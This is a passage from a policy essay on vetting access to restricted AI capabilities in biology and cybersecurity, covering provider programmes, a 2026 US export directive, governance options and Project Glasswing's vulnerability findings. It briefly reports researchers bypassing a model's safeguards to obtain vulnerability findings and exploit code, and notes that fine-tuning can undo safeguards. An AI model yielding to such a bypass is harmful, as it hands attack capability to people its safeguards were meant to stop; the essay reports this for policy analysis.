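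The framework also barely addresses whether approved users can protect their access. It recommends a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists, and licences that forbid users of level 3 and level 4 tools from passing on copies, but these measures would do little to stop someone from using a stolen password.

Another weakness is that the checks depend on a risk level that developers will often have to assign themselves. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they wrote their guidance for the many developers who can't get one. A developer who mistakenly puts a level 3 tool in level 1 would release it to everyone without any checks.

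### Letting institutions vouch

An AI provider may not be the best judge of a scientist it doesn't know, and *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes leaving much of the vetting to the scientist's employer. Because content filters can't reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous, the paper proposes looking more closely at the user, as banks do with their customers.

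Under "know your customer" rules against money laundering, banks must verify who their customers are, refuse people under sanctions and look harder at risky cases. They must then watch transactions for suspicious patterns. Feldman and colleagues adapt this into three tiers of protection, all of which apply to every user.

- **Institutional gatekeeping.** Researchers apply through their university, company or laboratory, which confirms their identity and role, judges the proposed use and vouches for them. The provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts.
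- **Output screening.** Software compares what the model produces with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The provider can hold a flagged result until a person has reviewed it.
- **Behavioural monitoring.** The provider looks for patterns over time that don't fit the user's stated research. A person has to review the case before the provider suspends anyone.

Providers would decide which institutions to trust, and would be stricter for riskier models. They might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee and does federally funded research under government oversight, and how well it has followed the rules before. They would refuse anyone on certain US government lists, such as those of sanctioned people and foreign terrorist organisations, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

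An applicant's stated purpose helps reviewers judge what the user does after approval. In the paper's example, a user generates sequences that resemble influenza proteins. A reviewer can quickly let the work continue if the user applied to develop a flu vaccine, but should look more closely if the user applied to study mitochondrial genomes.

The penalties would be stricter than most bank customers are used to. Someone who misused a model would lose access, and providers would share lists of such people to keep them from moving to another company. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its researchers.

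This threat should make institutions careful, perhaps too careful. A university that could lose access for its whole biology department can easily protect itself by vouching only for people it already knows well. The scheme also relies on one institution to confirm each applicant's identity, affiliation and need, so a careless institution can get all three wrong.

Feldman and colleagues argue that providers could adopt the framework immediately through their terms of service, without new laws. But they report no trial of it and leave the thresholds for flagging a user to be worked out in practice. They also accept that a state could set up a front institution, that a patient insider would be hard to detect, and that the framework can't control a model people run themselves.

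### What companies ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI cover the same four questions, with more emphasis on security than either proposal.

**Identity.** Individuals who apply to the Cyber Verification Program need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and business registration number, according to Anthropic. For its biology tier, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the organisation. Less is public about its identity checks in cybersecurity. On the Daybreak application page, OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one, but doesn't specify which documents it accepts.

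**Institution.** Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, requires only a business check and a description of the work. Red Team Access, which covers exploit development, requires evidence that Anthropic can check independently. A testing firm can qualify if it has a recognised accreditation or if the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities credits it with a recent discovery. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and show that its members have relevant experience. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

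The life sciences programmes use different evidence. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other signs of good governance, before granting it special access.

**Need.** OpenAI's biology terms require the purpose of the research to fit the institution's mission, and approval covers only the activities in the application. Anthropic asks cyber applicants what their team does and how it will use Claude. Applicants for Specialized Access, the highest tier, must also explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. That explanation is a better test of need than a job title, because an applicant can work in the right field and still have no use for the extra capability.

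**Security.** OpenAI's biology form asks customers to confirm that staff can report misconduct, for example anonymously, and that they have basic controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. A named person must be responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the programme. Customers also have to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, which is more realistic when someone there is supposed to be looking for it.

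Anthropic's requirements become stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Until 15 December, customers must also replace their API keys at least every seven days. After that date, they must use a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. The rules on keys make a stolen key much less useful, because it expires within a week.

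Most of this depends on trusting customers, however. They attest that they have the controls, and neither company's application instructions describe inspections like those at laboratories that hold dangerous microbes. OpenAI treats false information as a serious breach of contract, but it may not discover a false statement until after something has gone wrong.

Even an honest, competent and secure applicant can be turned down because of where the capability might end up afterwards. In October, Anthropic said it may reject organisations whose main business isn't defensive, or whose legal environment creates a risk that they could be forced to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

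Biologists have had less guidance on who qualifies. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme, it gave no list of eligibility criteria like the one for cybersecurity. Separately, it told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. That could help a small laboratory with a good project, but only if it hears about the grants and applies in time.

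Waiting times are short compared with older schemes. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait. A security researcher on the website AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon, under the earlier version of the programme. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a check doesn't have to delay honest work for long.

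### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them have bad intentions. The check catches 8 of those 10 (80%) and wrongly rejects about 500 of the other 9,990 (5%).

The check stops eight of the ten ill-intentioned applicants. It also turns away 5% of the 9,990 honest ones, or about 500 people. The share who mean harm falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 4,700 among the roughly 9,490 approved.

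That is a real improvement, but only eight of the roughly 508 rejected applicants meant harm, which is less than 2%, so a rejection is very weak evidence against anyone. If providers put every rejected applicant on a shared list, they would shut about 500 honest people out of every participating company. Feldman and colleagues would list only users who had lost access because of misuse, which is much safer if somebody has properly investigated each case.

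A stricter check might catch nine of the ten and wrongly reject 15% of the rest. One ill-intentioned applicant would then get through instead of two, and about 1,500 honest people would be turned away instead of about 500. Stopping one more person from getting help with a pandemic virus could well justify 1,000 more wrongful rejections, but stopping one more from getting help with an ordinary software exploit probably wouldn't.

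Monitoring is another way to reduce the risk. Suppose it detects one of the two ill-intentioned users who got through and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The provider then has about 96 accounts to examine, only one of which belongs to someone who means harm. Suspending them all automatically would be unfair to the 95 honest users, but a reviewer can read 96 sets of conversations and ask users for an explanation before taking away any access. A false alarm therefore harms an honest user much less than a rejection at the start.

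Monitoring also covers people the example leaves out, such as a thief who takes over an honest user's account or a user whose intentions change after approval. It is based on what people do with a capability rather than on what they could show during vetting. But it only starts to work once the user asks questions, which may be too late if a single answer gives them what they need.

The real rates may be much worse. Someone planning serious harm can study the requirements and prepare for them, so catching 80% could be optimistic. Providers will also find it hard to measure how well their checks work. They can learn about wrongful rejections from people who complain, but an ill-intentioned user who gets through has good reason to stay quiet. Because so few applicants are ill-intentioned, a company could also run a poor check for years without a visible failure.

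### Applicants without a well-known institution

Wrongful rejections would fall mostly on honest applicants who lack the expected documents, not at random as in the example. Carter and Butchello observe that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The signs of trust in *Know Your Scientist* have a similar bias, since a good laboratory in a poorer country may have no formal biosafety committee and is unlikely to have US federal funding.

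Independent researchers have better access in cybersecurity, where they can at least get Defense Access, than in biology, where OpenAI's tier is for organisations only. Feldman and colleagues defend limiting access to organisations. They argue that someone who has no institution and takes no part in advanced research has little reason to use, on their own, a tool that could design a pandemic virus. Their argument seems right for the most dangerous tools, because turning a design into anything useful takes a laboratory. It is less convincing for a general model that might refuse to help an independent scientist analyse published data.

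Small firms face more paperwork. A penetration testing firm with none of the usual accreditations can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must show that it registered at least a year ago, has at least two testers with recognised certifications, and has recently worked for a client. Anthropic is right to offer this route, though a skilled tester who started a one-person company last month can't use it.

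Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some might fear losing funding or being intimidated because of what they study. A log of every question a researcher asks would be more sensitive than a name on a register, so a provider that wants these scientists to apply has to convince them that it will protect its records.

### Making the checks fairer

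The simplest remedy is to accept more kinds of evidence. Carter and Butchello would let providers accept a reasonable explanation from someone who has no publications or well-known employer. One of their interviewees wanted people to make these decisions, because an automated check can't distinguish an unusual laboratory from a fake one. Accepting such explanations would help honest applicants but also give persuasive liars a better chance, so it makes most sense for tools with moderate risk.

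**Institutional sponsorship.** *Know Your Scientist* proposes letting an institution sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher. The institution checks the person and the project, takes responsibility for oversight, and faces consequences if the person misuses the model. This helps people with good connections. Feldman and colleagues also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which seems unfair because the institution may have refused out of legal caution or because nobody there knew the applicant.

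A funder or research network may be a better sponsor for a small lab, because it already knows the lab's work. Carter and Butchello suggest that such groups could run shared platforms for biological tools and treat membership as part of the check. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools. Shared platforms would also help academic developers, who often lack the staff to keep vetting users. But computing and upkeep are expensive, and foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government.

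Anthropic already uses a simple form of vouching for ordinary subscriptions. In August, it offered scientists 10,000 subscription places for a year, with standard places free. The head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution applies and, once verified, can add the laboratory's other members. The offer makes Claude cheaper for poorer laboratories, but it doesn't give them the restricted capabilities.

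Anthropic lets rejected cyber applicants reapply after seven days. In the invented example, if everyone who was rejected reapplied once and the check's mistakes were independent each time, the number of honest applicants shut out would fall from 500 to about 25. The number of ill-intentioned people who got in would rise from two to between three and four.

A second application helps people who forgot a document or chose the wrong account, but not those whom the criteria wrongly exclude. Someone rejected for lacking a registered company, for example, will probably still lack one a week later. These applicants need an appeal to somebody who can consider other evidence. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and deadlines to each provider. Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines and neutral appeals for virus data, and AI companies could adopt both without weakening any of their checks.

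**Shared credentials.** A researcher who wants to use models from two companies currently has to apply to each. Even within Anthropic's cyber programme, approval for one of a customer's accounts doesn't carry over to its others. If providers accepted a common credential, such as a certificate from a scientific society, applicants would have to prove who they are only once. Small laboratories would benefit most, because they have no compliance office to fill in forms. But someone who obtained a credential by fraud could use it with every participating provider. Each company would still have to ask about need and security, which depend on the capability and on how the customer plans to use it.

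**Supervised use.** The NTI framework allows lighter checks when the provider hosts a tool and monitors its use, so closer monitoring can make up for the weaker credentials of someone without a famous employer. Hosting also helps laboratories that lack the computers and specialists to run a model themselves, which is why Carter and Butchello consider it important for fairness.

Alternatively, an approved organisation could do the sensitive work. Anthropic's managed cybersecurity services work this way, and the customer receives only the finished results. A small company can get its systems tested without qualifying for exploit development itself. Biologists could make similar arrangements with approved laboratories, but they would have to share unpublished ideas with possible competitors.

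### Safety researchers need a different kind of access

AI safety researchers fit poorly into all these schemes because they may need to examine or alter the model itself, while most applicants want it to answer more questions. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They found that insufficient access often limited the work, and that the access researchers needed varied greatly between research areas.

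They recommended that companies build special research APIs that would show the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, keep older versions available so that others can repeat an experiment, and let researchers fine-tune the model. Researchers would also get access to families of related models, such as versions with and without particular training, to see what the training changed.

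Requests from people who study or test AI models are hard to sort into ranked access tiers. Someone studying how models deceive people might need to fine-tune one but have no interest in virology. *Know Your Scientist* assumes that a user's activity should match a stated research purpose, but a researcher testing safeguards has to send requests that would look suspicious from anyone else. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* addresses this by treating auditors and safeguard testers as a separate class with structured access to both of its upper tiers.

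Fine-tuning is the hardest permission to grant because it can undo a model's safeguards. A safety researcher with that permission could get a model to do more than an approved biologist could, and so could anyone who stole the researcher's account. A provider can reduce this risk by checking the training data, running the fine-tuning on its own servers, and letting the researcher study the altered model there without receiving a copy.

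## Who has the authority to decide who gets access?

By default, the company that built a model decides who gets its restricted capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own criteria, judge applicants against them and can end a customer's access when they choose. In the United States they do this under contracts and voluntary commitments, without a licensing law.

They also decide what to restrict. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A government can overrule such decisions, as the US government did in June.

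### The June 2026 directive

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

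American users could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Vetting didn't solve this problem even for Mythos, because Anthropic had approved organisations, which may employ people of many nationalities.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

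Anthropic replied that this revealed nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model because of one would stop nearly all new launches if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

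If Anthropic's test results were right, the shutdown took very little away from attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they covered only what was in Amazon's report. Officials might reasonably have worried that the same bypass would work on more dangerous requests, since Fable's weights contain all of Mythos's capabilities. The government hasn't published its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it had evidence that the bypass worked on such requests.

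Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how officials had done so. It asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### The terms of return

On 26 June, the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with the new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report.

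Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- Designated officials will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its reports on threats before publishing them.
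- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it isn't clear whether the government made any of them a condition. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

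The end of the controls also didn't restore access to Mythos 5 for foreign Glasswing partners. They still had none on 30 June, and Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on when they would get it. From then on, an understanding between the company and officials kept them out, rather than a published order that somebody could challenge.

### Why access can count as an export

Export controls usually stop goods or technical information from leaving a country. US rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", because the person could take the knowledge home. Under the June directive, a French vaccine researcher in Boston lost access on the same grounds as one in Lyon.

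Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. The law firm warns that the duty to comply may extend well beyond the developer. For example, an American software company might have built Fable into a coding tool that sends requests to the model automatically. If a foreign employee uses the tool, the company may be making a deemed export even if nobody there has opened Fable. The law firm advises companies to find all of these connections, work out which foreign nationals can reach the model and keep records of when they cut off access.

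Deemed export does not fit a hosted model well. An engineer who sees a controlled blueprint has received the technology itself, but someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights. The directive controlled all access, so it applied equally to a request for an exploit and a request to correct an essay, whereas Anthropic's classifiers distinguish between the two, though they make mistakes.

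Nationality is also a poor sign of who will misuse a model. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist who worked for the US Army. Export controls make more sense against foreign governments, which might use their citizens' access to copy a model or plan attacks. But a government with good intelligence services can probably find an American account to use.

The H5N1 papers fell under export controls only because of the plan to limit their circulation. If regulators treated AI the same way, a company that carefully vetted its users might face restrictions that a company publishing its weights would avoid.

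### The US government's role since June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. According to R&D World (2026), the government asks developers for access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber capability determines which models the order covers. A model that is dangerous mainly in biology might therefore escape review, and smaller open-weight models do escape it for now.

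Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the administration to replace case-by-case decisions by officials with a settled procedure, Axios reported in late June (*Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*, 2026). No law has established one. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that concentrates on independent audits and internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

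More rules may follow. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). A White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on three areas of risk, one of which is biosecurity and dual-use applications (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

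The government may already have more control than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The report doesn't name the models or give the grounds for rejecting them, so outsiders can't check it. It is still plausible, because companies that remember what happened in June have good reason to agree to voluntary requests.

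The US government also influences who gets vetted access. It helped Anthropic develop its life sciences programme and helps review applicants for the highest cyber tier. It seems to have more influence over foreign users' access. Anthropic had announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September. A laboratory in Lyon that met all of Anthropic's criteria could still have had to wait for an arrangement with the US government.

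Anthropic itself still judges most applications for the current version, Mythos 5.2. As of early December, Anthropic and OpenAI run their access schemes day to day, while the US government can test their models early, influence which groups of users get access first, and stop access altogether if it is willing to use export law again.

### The cryptography findings

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported these AI-produced findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

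Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop those models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This goes further than the programmes for cybersecurity and biology. An outside cryptographer can apply to use Mythos, but the statement describes no way to apply to see the findings. There is a reasonable case for secrecy while banks and websites replace the affected systems, which will take time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But independent experts can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, or whether secrecy is still justified, unless the companies or the government let them in.

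Earlier that week, Anthropic had been much more open about a different result. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the company announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, and independent cryptographers concluded that the attack wasn't practical. Outsiders could correct any exaggerated fears about the attack because Anthropic had published the work.

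How far the government went is disputed. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China would steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since pushed back on reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

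### The EU, the UK and China

European law also leaves the choice of users mainly to the company. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard but doesn't specify who should pass the vetting. The Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer that refuses.

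In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models such as Fable but doesn't license the people who use them.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. They require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, and they restrict what models may produce. They regulate who may offer a model more than which scientists may use a dangerous capability.

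A vaccine researcher in Europe who wants to use a restricted American model depends mostly on an American company and, at times, on the US government. European regulators can remove a model from their market, but they have no comparable way to make Anthropic approve a European laboratory.

### Should companies decide?

Restricting access requires three decisions: which capabilities to restrict, what criteria users must meet to regain them, and whether each applicant meets those criteria. The same body doesn't have to make all three.

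The best argument for leaving all of this to companies is that they know their models and can act quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the June bypass, and it aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier in two days. Speed matters because criteria written for one model may be out of date a few months later. R&D World cites an estimate that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

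An AI company that decides who gets access has a conflict of interest, because it also sells that access. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and had to convince investors that they were growing quickly while convincing governments that their models were safe. A company might approve a large customer too readily, or turn down a laboratory that works with a competitor. It can also gain from warning about its own products if the warnings lead to rules that suit it, a concern that ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises.

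There is little public evidence that this conflict has made vetting too lax. Anthropic launched Fable with safeguards so broad that many customers complained, which must have cost it some business. The conflict might start to weaken vetting if a rival began to win those customers with looser rules. Outsiders would also struggle to notice lax vetting, since they don't see the applications.

### Should the state issue licences?

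A government can require every developer to restrict access, including those that would rather not. Its intelligence agencies may know about threats that a company can't see, and voters can at least remove the politicians in charge. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on 30 November that only a law can make all companies comply, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The Federal Select Agent Program shows that a government can check thousands of individual scientists and keep a good safety record.

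Politics and delay are the main drawbacks. The June directive took effect immediately and gave no detailed reasons, yet it led to the shutdown of a product used around the world. A licensing law could require evidence and a hearing before another such shutdown, though a government could still use its national security powers in what it considered an emergency.

Delay is harder to prevent by law. A 30-day review takes up more than half of a 49-day gap between releases, unless it overlaps with the company's own testing. If officials also had to approve every user, they might cause delays like those at dbGaP, where one committee took two months to handle requests that others handled in a few days.

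A licensing system can also end up serving the companies it regulates. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Large developers can afford audits and compliance staff more easily than new ones can. This is a good reason to define a law's requirements carefully, but it isn't much of an argument for letting the large developers write the rules alone.

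### Could an independent body do it?

An independent body wouldn't be selling access itself, and it could employ specialists who understand both the models and the science. It might also set common criteria for all providers, so that a virologist wouldn't face a different test at each one. The companies have shown interest in the idea. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies have also discussed creating a standards body together.

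A voluntary body that decides who gets access may be unable to enforce its rulings. Journals, for example, were free to ignore the advice of the biosecurity board that reviewed the H5N1 papers. A company that disliked a ruling could leave, and a developer that had never joined could release a similar model to everyone. The body might also hesitate to rule against the largest companies if they founded and paid for it.

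A legislature could fix much of this by requiring developers to follow the body's decisions and to fund the body through a fixed levy. Politicians would then influence the outcome through a public statute and appointments, which are slower than a private letter but easier to contest.

Companies seem best placed to judge individual applicants, because that work requires speed and knowledge of what the model can do. They are less suited to make the final decision on which capabilities to restrict or what counts as a legitimate user, because those choices affect people who have no contract with them. In biology, a mistake could harm people in countries where the model isn't sold.

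### Appeals, transparency and liability

An applicant rejected from Anthropic's cyber programme can reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic. A real appeal would go to somebody outside the company, who would need the company's reasons, a deadline and the power to reverse the decision. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, examined the proposals of five large developers and found a variety of ideas "without clear rules". They treat recourse, the ability to challenge a decision, as one of the basic elements AI governance needs.

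When Anthropic complained in June, it wanted a transparent and fair process before the government took away its product. Applicants might ask for the same. Anthropic can cut off its own customers at any time if it sees activity that it thinks breaks its policies, and a mistake could badly hurt a security firm whose work depends on Mythos. A provider may have to suspend a suspicious account at once, but it can still explain the decision afterwards and let a neutral person review it.

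Appeals help only people who know that a decision has affected them. If the NSA quietly rejects a model, the researchers who would have used it never find out, so they can't argue that it would have helped them. Officials have a good reason to keep their tests secret, because attackers could learn from a published test what the government is looking for. That reason doesn't apply to the number of models reviewed, the number held back or the average delay.

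Companies could publish figures on applications, refusals and suspensions, as the Federal Select Agent Program does every year without naming the people it turns away (18 in 2024). Breaking the figures down by country and type of institution would also show whether small laboratories and foreign scientists are being shut out.

Liability is the least settled part. Under OpenAI's biology terms, customers must cover certain costs if they break the rules and third parties bring claims. This settles who pays between the company and its customer, but it doesn't help a victim if the customer is a small laboratory with no money. A court would then have to consider whether OpenAI was careless in approving the laboratory or ignoring warning signs. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, filed on 1 June, shows that states are willing to sue developers, but it concerns risks to children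 who use ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how a judge would handle a case involving a vetted biologist.

Liability rules would also affect whom companies approve. If a provider had to pay for every harm caused by an approved user, it would have a strong reason to refuse anyone unusual, since a vaccine researcher it wrongly rejected would be unlikely to win damages for a discovery that never happened. If it were never liable, it would have little financial reason to check applicants carefully. A compromise would be to hold a provider liable only if it had failed to follow published criteria or monitor its accounts. Courts could apply that rule only if somebody other than the provider had approved the criteria.

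## What do vetted users gain, and what does the restriction cost everyone else?

Withholding a capability by default is worthwhile only if approved users do something valuable with it and everyone else doesn't lose too much. Cybersecurity now has several months of results to judge this by, while biology has far fewer results.

### Giving defenders a lead

Supporters of vetted access want the people who protect computers to have better AI than the people who attack them, a strategy known as differential access. How strict the access rules should be depends on how dangerous the capability is. A developer can offer low-risk capabilities to everybody and encourage defenders to adopt them, for example with early access or funding. For riskier capabilities, it can vet users and set up tiers of access. Only a few chosen defenders would get the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that give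 a small criminal group the abilities of a state.

Even the strictest version of the restriction leaves some defenders with access. An enemy might steal the model or build a similar one, and defenders who had never used such a model would be unprepared.

The lead is useful only if attackers can't get a similar capability elsewhere for some time, and if the chosen defenders have the skill to use it and the security to keep it from being stolen. Their work should also protect other people, because many schools, hospitals and water companies can't afford even basic security tools. A browser maker that fixes a flaw protects everyone who installs the update, so it makes sense to start with companies like that.

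Anthropic followed this reasoning in Project Glasswing. The project's launch partners in April 2026, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to Mythos Preview, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

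### What the partners found

The best-known result comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser after an early version of Mythos Preview found them. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, according to the Mozilla announcement that security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

The model may not explain the whole increase. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* describes a system that built and ran its own test cases to confirm each suspected bug, which would have helped any model. Sceptics noticed that Mozilla's security advisory credited Claude with only three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, known as CVEs (Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026)). One entry can cover many bugs, so both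 numbers may be right, but outsiders can't confirm the larger number from the advisory.

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and applications, used the model on more than 50 of its code repositories. It found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers', according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026).

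Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, write code to test its idea and try again if the test failed. The company saw this as new because other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs but usually stopped before showing that an attacker could use them. These abilities save defenders a lot of checking and can reveal that a bug they had ignored for years is dangerous, but attackers would want them too.

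After a month, the roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities from April to July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of them had been rated high or critical (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

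Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That assumes the other partners found flaws at a similar rate, but partners with more to report may have been more likely to answer.

### How many flaws got fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Early patch rates were low for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, or about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

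Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many were still early in that period. Some patches probably went uncounted because nobody announced them. Volunteers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

If the early date had been the main problem, the number of fixes should have risen sharply by autumn. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the total number of findings grew from 26,153 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity writes that this "looks like a staggering failure to me".

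The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. Garrity's own list has 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also notes that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202. The ledger covers Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, so it misses much of what partners fixed in their own code. Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws in April, although *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents that number as the result of the whole project.

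The trend is still a bad sign. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, about 35,700 findings had no recorded fix in November. At the rate of the previous two months, clearing them would take more than 300 years. Either the ledger is missing most of the fixes, or open-source maintainers are falling further behind every week, or both.

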